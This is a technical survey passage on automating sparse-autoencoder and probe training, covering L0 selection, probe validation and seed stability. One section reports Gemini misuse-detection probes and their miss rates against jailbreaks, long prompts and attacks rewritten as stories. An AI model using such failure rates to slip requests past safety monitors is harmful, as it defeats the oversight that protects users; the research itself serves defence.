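A single L0 might not suit every latent, either. BatchTopK applies one threshold to the whole dictionary, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs that such an SAE can be too sparse and not sparse enough at the same time. A language model may also not have a definite number of active concepts. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked about a nearly endless supply of ever less important concepts. An author replied that this is a question of width, because L0 depends only on how many concepts are active at once, "hopefully" a small number. That may be true, but if concepts fade gradually from strong to negligible,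 the number that count as active depends on the chosen cutoff.

If the estimate for Gemma is typical, many public SAEs have too low an L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso collected the L0 values listed in SAELens for SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. Most were below 100, and values below 50 were common. But these SAEs span many models, layers and widths, and they found that the right L0 changes with width. Many of these SAEs are probably too sparse, but the number is unknown.

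Newer releases use similar targets. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the model card for one set of its SAEs, gives targets of 10 to 20, 30 to 60 and 60 to 150, for widths from 16,000 to 1 million. Even the highest target is below the range for Gemma-2-2b. These SAEs are for a different model, so the targets may still be right, but we can't assume that the "large" setting is large enough.

### Searching for L0 during training

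Training dozens of SAEs to find one number is expensive. The runs up to an L0 of 250 on Gemma alone used 12.5 billion tokens. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore tried to find the minimum of $c_{\text{dec}}$ within a single run. They identify four difficulties:

- The curve is nearly flat just above the correct L0, so the search has little to guide it.
- $c_{\text{dec}}$ responds to a change in L0 only after many steps, which makes it easy to overshoot or oscillate.
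- The search must not drop below the correct L0 even briefly, because the damage may be permanent.
- Individual measurements are noisy.

The search starts with L0 too high. Every 100 training steps, it measures $c_{\text{dec}}$, averaged over the last 10 steps to reduce noise, and compares it with the previous measurement. If $m_t$ and $m_{t+1}$ are the two values and $\delta$ is the change in L0 between them, the estimated slope is

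$$g = \frac{m_{t+1} - m_t}{\delta}$$

For example, if lowering L0 by 2 reduces $c_{\text{dec}}$ from 0.0200 to 0.0198, the slope is $+0.0001$. A positive slope means a lower L0 gives a lower $c_{\text{dec}}$, so L0 should keep falling. The code passes the slope to Adam, a standard optimiser, which chooses the next L0. Optional limits keep the slope between $-1$ and 1 and set a minimum and maximum size for each change in L0.

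To carry the search across the flat region, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjust the slope first:

$$g_b = g - b\,|g|, \qquad b = 0.1$$

They say this nudges L0 downwards, but the formula as printed appears to do the opposite. It turns a slope of 1 into 0.9 and a slope of $-1$ into $-1.1$. An optimiser that minimises $c_{\text{dec}}$ lowers L0 when the slope is positive and raises it when the slope is negative, so the adjustment weakens downward moves and strengthens upward ones. Unless the code reverses the sign elsewhere, reimplementing the search from the paper would make L0 drift up in the flat region.

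The search works very well on artificial data, but on real language models Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that it "requires a lot of hyperparameter tuning", which limits its usefulness. To avoid choosing $k$, a user has to choose five less familiar numbers, because the starting L0, the value of $b$, Adam's learning rate and the limits on each change all have a big effect on how quickly and aggressively the search moves.

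It is also hard to tell whether those numbers are good. Researchers can compare the final L0 with the true L0 on artificial data, but on a language model the closest substitute is the result of a full sweep, and running one makes the search unnecessary. The search would save compute only if settings tuned on one layer or model also worked on others, and there is no published evidence that they do.

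For now, a plain sweep looks better for an automated pipeline. The code would train SAEs on a fixed grid of L0 values, calculate $c_{\text{dec}}$ for each and choose from those with the lowest values. This takes a lot of compute, but the amount is known in advance, and because each run keeps its L0 constant, the result can't depend on how L0 changed during training. The minimum is broad, so the code also needs a rule for choosing within it. In the experiments with 50 concepts, too high an L0 left many latents intact and too low an L0 left none, which favours the upper end of the minimum, but the LessWrong experiment is a reason not to go much higher.

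### JumpReLU SAEs may find the target themselves

JumpReLU SAEs might make even the sweep unnecessary, since on artificial data their L0 stayed near the true number of active concepts over a wide range of $\lambda$. A pipeline could train a few JumpReLU SAEs with widely spaced values of $\lambda$, find a range where L0 hardly changes, and choose a $\lambda$ from the middle of it. That would need far less precision than finding the minimum of a shallow curve.

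It's uncertain whether language models have such a plateau. The artificial concepts had an average strength of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15, which left a wide gap between present and absent concepts. Real activations may have no such gap. In the GPT-2 small experiments by Bussmann and colleagues, L0 fell from 64 to 16 as $\lambda$ rose fivefold, with no sign of a plateau. There could still be one at a higher L0, and those experiments used a different JumpReLU training method.

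Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs with Anthropic's method, in which the error signal also passes through the thresholds to the rest of the SAE's weights. They suspect this helps keep the thresholds and encoder coordinated. They found that a high L0 harmed JumpReLU SAEs less than BatchTopK SAEs, perhaps because each JumpReLU latent learns its own threshold. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, researchers seem to have ignored the method at first because Anthropic published it without sample code or benchmarks.

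If JumpReLU SAEs do settle near the right L0, a controller with a fixed target can push them away from it. For example, if 34 concepts are active on average and the target is set to 25, the controller will keep raising $\lambda$ until L0 falls below the plateau, and the user won't find out that the plateau existed.

### Other criteria

*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* proposes training with two values of $k$ at once and adding the errors, $\mathcal{L}_{k_1} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{k_2}$. Its experiment used values of 4 and 8, and the true L0 was about 5. With $\lambda = 1$ some mixing remained, and with $\lambda = 20$ the SAE recovered all the true concepts. This is promising, but a language model's true L0 and true concepts are unknown, so we can't check that the two values of $k$ lie on either side of the true L0, or choose $\lambda$ by comparing the SAE with the true concepts.

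*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies et al., 2025) uses the length of each activation to determine how many latents are active. If all dictionary directions were perpendicular and had length 1, the latent vector would be as long as the activation, by Pythagoras' theorem. The SAE therefore activates latents from the largest down until the two lengths are as close as possible, and an extra loss penalises any remaining difference. According to the paper, this removes the need to tune $k$.

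The weight of the extra loss has a large effect on L0, however. On layer 6 of GPT-2, Lee and colleagues obtained these values:

| Weight of the extra loss | L0 |
|---|---|
| 1/128 | 315 |
| 1/64 | 1,110 |
| 1/32 | 2,037 |
| 1/16 | 2,344 |

They use 1/32, a common weight for auxiliary losses, and say they don't know why other weights do worse. Activations in this model have only 768 entries, so an SAE with 2,037 active latents is hardly sparse. Its reconstruction is excellent, but so is that of a TopK SAE with half as many active latents. The theory gives little support either. The proof's upper bound on the difference between the two lengths applies only if the dictionary's directions are close enough to perpendicular, and 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions can't be.

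A more principled criterion comes from data compression. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, prefer the SAE that allows the shortest description of the activations. To describe one activation, someone has to state which latents are active and what their values are. With $D$ latents and $B$ bits per value, this takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. For a published GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per value, the result is 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for the 768 original numbers. At the other extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token passage has an L0 of 1, but it takes about 2,000 bits just to identify the latent. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them.) Extreme sparsity is therefore expensive, which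 a penalty on L0 alone does not take into account.

A more exact version uses the entropy of each latent, which is the average number of bits needed to record whether it is active. In the two-concept example, suppose there is no limit on how many latents the SAE can activate. The separated dictionary has latents that are active 80% and 40% of the time, which takes $0.72 + 0.97 = 1.69$ bits. The alternative has one latent for the first concept alone and one for the pair, each active 40% of the time, which takes 1.94 bits. Both reconstruct every input perfectly. The alternative has the lower L0, 0.8 against 1.2, but the separated dictionary, which is the correct one, has the shorter description. This doesn't hold for all data. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that a separate latent for a pair gives a shorter description if the two concepts occur together often enough.

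To apply the criterion, one fixes the largest acceptable error, trains a set of SAEs that meet it and keeps the one with the shortest description. On images of handwritten digits, this picked an SAE whose latents resembled pen strokes. The latents of sparser SAEs looked like whole digits, and those of denser SAEs looked like small fragments. The procedure chooses both L0 and width, but it still needs a sweep and a manually set error threshold. The paper acknowledges that the sweep may take a lot of compute. The threshold for the digits was a mean squared error of 0.0150, and a language model would need a different value.

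## Automatic training and selection of probes

Probes look much easier to automate than SAEs. They come with labels, so a pipeline can score each candidate on examples it did not train on, and nobody has to guess how many concepts are active. The training problem is simpler too. With a fixed penalty on large weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(w, b) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}(w, b) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

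where $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second derivatives of this loss with respect to $w$ form the matrix

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,a_i a_i^\top + \mu I$$

The sum has no downward curvature in any direction, and $\mu I$ adds upward curvature in every direction, so the loss has a single minimum. Any optimiser run to convergence therefore finds the same probe, whatever the random seed.

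The penalty matters because an activation often has more entries than the dataset has examples, and then some direction usually separates the two classes perfectly. Without a penalty, larger weights along that direction would then always lower the loss, so the loss would have no minimum and the result would depend on when training stops.

Training also has to converge, and using the same procedure for every probe can put the simplest at a disadvantage. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on 12 public datasets with the same 1,000-step procedure as their larger probes. Its median AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.814, compared with 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression. They attribute the gap to settings tuned for probes with at least ten times as many parameters.

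### What the pipeline still has to fix

Even when fitting a probe is perfectly repeatable, the pipeline's author still has to make at least seven choices. Most of the examples below come from Kramár and colleagues, who built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which compared ordinary probes with probes built on SAE latents.

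- **Layer.** Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B because ordinary probes did best there. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* has a rule that code can follow: take the layer with the lowest probe loss on the training images, then report results on separate images.
- **Token position or pooling.** A probe can read the last token, average over all tokens, or take the highest score anywhere in the text.
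- **Regularisation.** Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten penalty strengths, spread over ten orders of magnitude.
- **Class balance.** Only 1,206 of the 3,175 training prompts in the Gemini work were ordinary benign requests, although these make up nearly all real traffic.
- **Decision threshold.** The best threshold depends on how many false alarms a missed case is worth.
- **Negative examples.** In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A probe can score well there by reading punctuation.
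- **Data split.** Kramár and colleagues made long test prompts by surrounding short attacks with code. Of 2,147 such prompts, 1,711 shared their core with the short training prompts and had to go.

Code can search over the first three and the threshold. The examples, their balance and the split determine what a good score means, so a search can't select them by score.

### Earlier attempts to make results depend less on the probe

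Before large language models, researchers mostly worried about the size of the probe. A big enough probe can learn almost any labelling, so high accuracy may reflect the probe and not the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising words. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, and measured it on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

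| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network can memorise far more. Ranking a model's layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

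Researchers using control tasks still had to choose a probe, and Hewitt and Liang picked the more selective settings by hand. A pipeline could maximise selectivity instead, but whoever built it would have to specify how much accuracy to give up. Others objected to the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the ideal solver is a pure memoriser and the task is little like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method was the least selective on a control task, although other tests had shown it to be the most selective. Its explanation is that a representation may also help predict the random tags. Activations do encode the word's identity, which alone determines its random tag.

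Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one in the same way, and Barez and colleagues describe them as a baseline for judging how well a probe performs.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measured effort as well as accuracy. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, sending that label takes $-\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.15$ bits. With a blind guess among 45 tags, it takes 5.5 bits. Bob also needs the probe, so the total must include the bits needed to communicate it.

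In their online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels blind. Both of them train a probe on those labels and use it to code the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, roughly doubling the data each time. With $K$ possible labels and blocks $B_1, \dots, B_m$, the total is

$$L_{\text{online}} = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{m} \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(y_i \mid a_i)}$$

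where $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block and $q_j$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before $B_j$. A property that a probe can learn from few examples gets a short code. Their variational code charges for the weights directly:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\Vert\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid a_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and $\beta$ is the distribution that training produces. The further $\beta$ is from $\alpha$, the more bits it takes to describe the probe.

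On ELMo's lowest layer, the default probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the online code was longer for the random tags (302 kilobits against 173). Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe sizes. Eight of the probes were more accurate on the random tags, but the code was longer for the random tags with all ten. Code length also varied less across five random seeds, whereas ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second with some seeds and lower accuracy with others.

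They conclude that no search for probe settings is necessary, which holds for their part-of-speech tests but less clearly elsewhere. They also compared ELMo with a version whose upper layers had random weights, on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. For the second layer, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random version (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), while the online code was shorter for the trained one (55 against 65). A pipeline would therefore have to specify which code it uses, along with the block sizes or the distribution $\alpha$. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still presents both codes as standard.

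*Pareto Probing* (2020) trains many probes instead of choosing one, and keeps each probe that no other beats on both accuracy and simplicity. It summarises these probes with one number, the area under the curve of best accuracy against complexity. That area is infinite without a maximum complexity, and the choice of maximum can change which representation scores higher. Suppose probes on representation A reach 60% accuracy from complexity 2 and 90% from complexity 6, while probes on B reach 80% from complexity 2 and never improve. With a maximum of 10, A scores $0.6 \times 4 + 0.9 \times 4 = 6.0$ and B scores $0.8 \times 8 = 6.4$. With a maximum of 20, A scores 15.0 and B scores 14.4.

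All three proposals measure what information a probe can extract, but the model may never use that information. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) mentions this among the objections to probing. Its probes need no optimiser, because each direction is the difference between the average activations of two sets of examples, but it still checks them against random labels and random directions. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) had argued that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls. The 2026 paper found that the scores from its two controls differ in spread, and it adjusts for that. A pipeline can run both controls with little compute.

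### Letting validation data choose

Current pipelines mostly choose probes by their performance on validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues used this approach to test whether SAEs are useful in practice. If SAE latents correspond to real concepts, a probe built on a few of them should do well, especially when data are scarce or unreliable.

They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks such as spotting front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and text about basketball players. For each dataset, they trained five kinds of probe on the last token's activation: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each kind of probe had ten candidate settings. For the SAE probes, they took the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression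 with an L1 penalty to them.

The code chose settings by validation AUC, using a validation method that depended on the number of examples. With more than 128 examples, it held out 20%. With 13 to 128, it used six-fold cross-validation, and with 4 to 12, it left out two examples at a time. With three or fewer, it had to use the training score.

They called their test the "quiver of arrows". Let $P$ be the pool of ordinary probes and $S$ the SAE probes. The pipeline picks the probe with the best validation AUC and reports only that probe's test AUC:

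$$p^*(P) = \arg\max_{p \in P} \text{AUC}_{\text{val}}(p), \qquad \text{gain} = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(P \cup S)\big) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(P)\big)$$

Because the pipeline chooses probes by validation AUC, adding SAE probes to the pool can lower the test AUC of the chosen probe. If an SAE probe has a validation AUC of 0.92 and a test AUC of 0.89, and logistic regression has 0.91 and 0.90, the pipeline picks the SAE probe and loses 0.01 in test AUC. Someone who needs a working probe faces the same risk. Choosing by test AUC would be much less fair, because adding SAE probes could never lower the highest score and would sometimes raise it by luck alone.

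With plenty of balanced data, the pipeline picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these settings.

In two further tests, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers could not use the selection rule. They instead compared logistic regression with one SAE probe chosen beforehand. In one test they flipped up to half of the training labels, and in the other they changed the test prompts, for instance by translating them. Logistic regression did better on average in both. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French.

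The choice of layer 20 favored the ordinary probes, since they performed best there. Kantamneni and colleagues also used test scores to decide which SAEs and how many latents to use, which favored the SAE probes and which they acknowledge as a slight leak. They note that entering several SAE probes gives the pipeline more chances to pick one that did well on validation data by luck. But SAE probes also did worse in direct comparisons, so the selection rule doesn't explain the result.

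The choice of candidate probes mattered more, because an automatic selection rule can't correct for a strong baseline that was left out. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that took each latent's maximum over the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. They then added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and used validation data to choose between the pooled and last-token versions of each type of probe. The share fell to 8.7%.

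### 499 thresholds against one

The artificial activations in *SynthSAEBench* allow a more direct comparison, because the true concepts are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a linear probe for each of the 4,096 most common concepts. The recipe is entirely fixed:

1. Sample 2 million activations and keep 20% for testing.
2. Train all 4,096 probes together for 10,000 steps, with batches of 4,096, a learning rate that starts at 0.003 and falls along a cosine curve, and a weight decay of 0.001. The loss gives extra weight to the rarer class.
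3. For each concept, try 499 thresholds on 200,000 samples drawn from the training portion, and keep the threshold with the highest F1.
4. Apply that threshold to the test samples.

The probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974 (precision 0.980, recall 0.968), compared with about 0.88 for the best SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the gap reflects a limitation of current SAEs.

However, the SAE latents were apparently not tuned the same way. The evaluation counts a latent as detecting its concept whenever its value is above zero, and the paper describes no search for a better cutoff. This search matters a great deal for the probes, because if the loss fully balances the classes and a concept occurs in 1% of inputs, a probe's output of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of only about 1%, and a cutoff of 0.5 would produce many false alarms.

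A latent could benefit as well. Suppose a concept occurs in 90 inputs, and its latent is active on 100 inputs, 80 of which contain the concept. Its F1 is $2 \times 80 / (100 + 90) = 0.84$. If a higher cutoff removes 15 false alarms and 2 correct detections, F1 rises to $2 \times 78 / (83 + 90) = 0.90$. A higher cutoff can't recover the 10 inputs that contain the concept but left the latent inactive. To recover those, the search would have to use the latent's value before the activation function sets it to zero.

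The probes also had labels and covered the 4,096 most common concepts, while the benchmark scored each latent on whichever concept its direction matched best. Some of the gap of about 0.09 may therefore come from the evaluation. Probes would probably still score higher after equal tuning, since Kantamneni and colleagues found the same ordering with AUC, which needs no threshold, and with a classifier trained on the latents. Running the same 499-threshold search on the latents would show how much of the gap remains.

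### An automatic search over 2,500 designs

Kramár and colleagues automated the design of the probe itself. Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has since used the findings to deploy such probes in Gemini. Probes trained on short prompts often fail on very long ones, where a harmful request may be a tiny part of the text.

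The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the versions that score best. It started from a plain attention probe, which takes a weighted average over tokens, and tried about 2,500 designs. Early on, it arrived at a design close to one the researchers had invented, which replaces the average with the highest-scoring token. The final design also uses the lowest score and learned gates, and its loss has two extra penalties.

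For the final comparison, the researchers trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the run with the lowest weighted error on validation data. The table compares the plain attention probe, AlphaEvolve's final design and the researchers' preferred design, which averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

| Test error | Plain attention | AlphaEvolve | Researchers' design |
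|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on very long benign prompts | 0.0% | 1.72% | 1.23% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 87.88% | 4.76% | 3.03% |
| Missed attacks spread over a conversation | 35.91% | 32.05% | 26.25% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.40% | 11.28% | 2.41% |
| Missed attacks that Gemini rewrote as stories | 43.39% | 27.61% | 42.46% |
| Weighted total | 3.53% | 2.53% | 2.64% |

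AlphaEvolve's search cut the weighted error by more than a quarter and matched the human design. When Kramár and colleagues resampled their seeds, the human design beat AlphaEvolve's in 51% of cases.

It is less clear whether the search found a design that works on new kinds of data. The largest gain was on long prompts, but AlphaEvolve's score included long-prompt data. (The score excluded benign long prompts according to the main text, but included them according to the appendix.) The score did not include jailbreaks, and the new design missed almost five times as many of them as the probe it started from. It did do better than that probe on the rewritten attacks, which were also new to it. On the 12 public datasets, where training and test data were similar, it performed about as well as plain attention.

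Running the resulting probes costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model as the classifier. Passing the 8% of prompts with the most uncertain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered the error further, although the error bars are wide. The design also made training less expensive. A plain attention probe trained on long prompts reached an error of 2.38%, but training it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts alone.

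People did much of the work involved in the search. Kramár and colleagues typically ran a small search, looked at measures it was not optimising, found out why those lagged behind, changed the setup and ran a larger one. Some early progress came from lucky seeds, so they had the code average over several. In a related search for jailbreak prompts, AlphaEvolve produced very long prompts that crashed the server, and the code counted the missing answers as successes, so they had to rewrite the metric. People kept revising what the pipeline searched for, so it was not hands-off, even though the search itself ran without them.

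They also changed the weights in the final metric once. At first, a missed attack counted 1, a false alarm on a harmless security question 2, and a false alarm on ordinary traffic 50. These weights let too many attacks through, so they raised the first to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they also tested as a classifier, moved from eighth place to first after the change, even though its answers were the same.

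## Random seeds, and the difference between repeatable and correct

Even if a pipeline sets the learning rate, L0, width and checkpoint by rule, leaving no human choice, the random seed $s$ can change the result. The seed usually determines the SAE's starting weights and the order of its training data. Unlike the loss of a logistic probe with a fixed penalty, an SAE's loss has many local minima, and the starting weights influence which one training reaches. Others can use a published seed to rebuild the same dictionary, but they can't tell from that seed alone whether another would have produced a different dictionary.

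### Measuring agreement between runs

Latents have no natural order, so latent 5 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing for more consistent SAEs, handle this by pairing each latent with exactly one latent from the other run. They choose the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. For runs $r$ and $t$ with $h$ latents each, the score is

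$$m(r,t) = \frac{1}{h}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\left|\cos\!\big(d_i^{(r)},\, d_{\pi(i)}^{(t)}\big)\right|$$

where $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing and $d_i^{(r)}$ is the direction of latent $i$ in run $r$. With $R$ runs, the seed-stability score is the average over all pairs of runs:

$$\text{seed stability} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{r<t} m(r,t)$$

Take two runs with three latents each. Run A learns the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Run B learns $(0,1,0)$, $(0.8,0.6,0)$ and $(0.96,0,0.28)$. Their similarities are:

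| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| A2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |

A1 is closest to B3, but that pairing would leave A3 with nothing similar. The best total, 2.08, comes from pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, so $m = 0.69$. If a third run scores 0.81 with A and 0.72 with B, the seed stability of the three runs is 0.74.

The nearest-neighbour average that Brzozowski and Chung used for aligned training takes less computation, but several latents can share a neighbour. B's latents score 1, 0.8 and 0.96, an average of 0.92, even though B has no good counterpart to A3. Unrelated dictionaries also score above zero. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the nearest one to any given direction has a similarity of about 0.15.

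### Same data, different latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights. Most of their experiments used an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents and 8 billion tokens. They computed the best pairing of latents between SAEs twice, once from the encoders and once from the decoders. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

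Two SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The trend suggests that some latents would have no counterpart however many seeds were added.

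The matching method matters little here, since Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share with nearest neighbours. This is convenient for a pipeline, because one-to-one pairing took 8 hours and over 300 GB of memory at 131,000 latents, according to an earlier EleutherAI post about the experiment. That post gave 53% where the paper gives 42%, for what looks like the same setup and threshold. The reason for the difference is unclear.

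Overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the width or $k$, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, L1 and Gated SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies found over 90% agreement, but with smaller L1 SAEs. The drop from 42% to 30% can't be attributed to width alone, because the model changed too. But overlap also fell with width in the Pythia experiments, which is evidence against the hope that a large enough SAE will list all of a model's concepts.

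Some unshared latents are interpretable. Shared latents had better explanations on average, but one seed produced an unshared latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation predicted its activity 86.5% of the time. The latent matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. A team that used the other seed would probably not have found the citation latent.

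### What the unstable latents contribute

Paulo and Belrose gave every latent equal weight, so a latent that is almost never active counted as much as one the SAE uses constantly. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked which latents reappear and how much they matter. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, again changing only the starting weights. For each latent in one SAE, they estimated the chance of finding it in another:

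$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{t=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\!\big(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(t)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

The average was about 0.75. A latent counted as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and as unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

They then deleted latents at random and measured the damage. Unstable latents are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%), so they deleted four unstable latents for every stable one. Deleting the unstable latents still hardly affected the reconstruction and had only a modest effect on the language model's predictions, while deleting the stable ones did much more harm. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%.

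This makes the 30% figure less alarming. If the same pattern holds on Llama, the latents that two seeds share account for most of the effect on the loss, and many of the rest detect rare fragments of text. Nobody seems to have checked this at 131,000 latents, though. Average effect is also a poor measure of importance for some purposes. A latent that detects a rare but dangerous request could matter a great deal to a safety team, even though deleting it would barely change the average loss.

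The unstable latents also share some structure. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 80 directions in general position and 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 with nearly every seed, but a given latent in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The runs found roughly the same plane but covered it with different directions. Something similar may happen in GPT-2, where a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one SAE worked about as well on another.

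The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the toy example suggests. The unstable latents in GPT-2 have an effective dimension of over 450, which is 59% to 65% of the full space. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance, so two seeds are bound to agree to some extent. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises in this way.

The type of SAE made a large difference:

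| Type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Longer training did not eliminate unstable latents, whose share in the main TopK setup levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Combining runs worked better. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents. An automated pipeline could do all of this by rule, but it would need several training runs for each finished SAE.

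### Should consistency be a goal?

Song and colleagues want researchers to treat agreement between runs as an essential test of an SAE and to report it routinely. If latents change with the seed, other teams can't easily replicate findings about them, and someone must relabel them after every retraining. They also argue that consistency matters when a company trains an SAE on private data and publishes only the dictionary, because outsiders can't check the latents against the data.

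"Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs" is optimistic that SAEs can be consistent. It reports a seed-stability score of 0.80 over three runs for TopK SAEs trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The most frequently active latents had an average similarity of 0.96 across runs, compared with 0.51 for the least active. Latents with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of paired latents' explanations from 1 to 10, pairs with a directional similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.28, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.71.

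The 0.80 is an average similarity, while the 42% found by Paulo and Belrose is a share above a strict threshold, so the two figures do not contradict each other. The 0.80 is also a best case, because Song and colleagues swept the settings for each type of SAE and reported those with the highest score.

Their theoretical argument uses a theorem about sparse codes. Suppose that no two different codes with at most $k$ active latents produce the same activation, and that the SAE reconstructs a sufficiently varied dataset without error. The dictionary is then unique, apart from the order and scale of its directions. The theorem guarantees this with a suitable set of

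$$n = k\binom{h}{k}^2$$

examples. With 16 latents and $k = 3$, that is 940,800 examples. With 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, the number has more than 360 digits. Fewer examples may well be enough, but the theorem doesn't say so, and real SAEs always leave some error.

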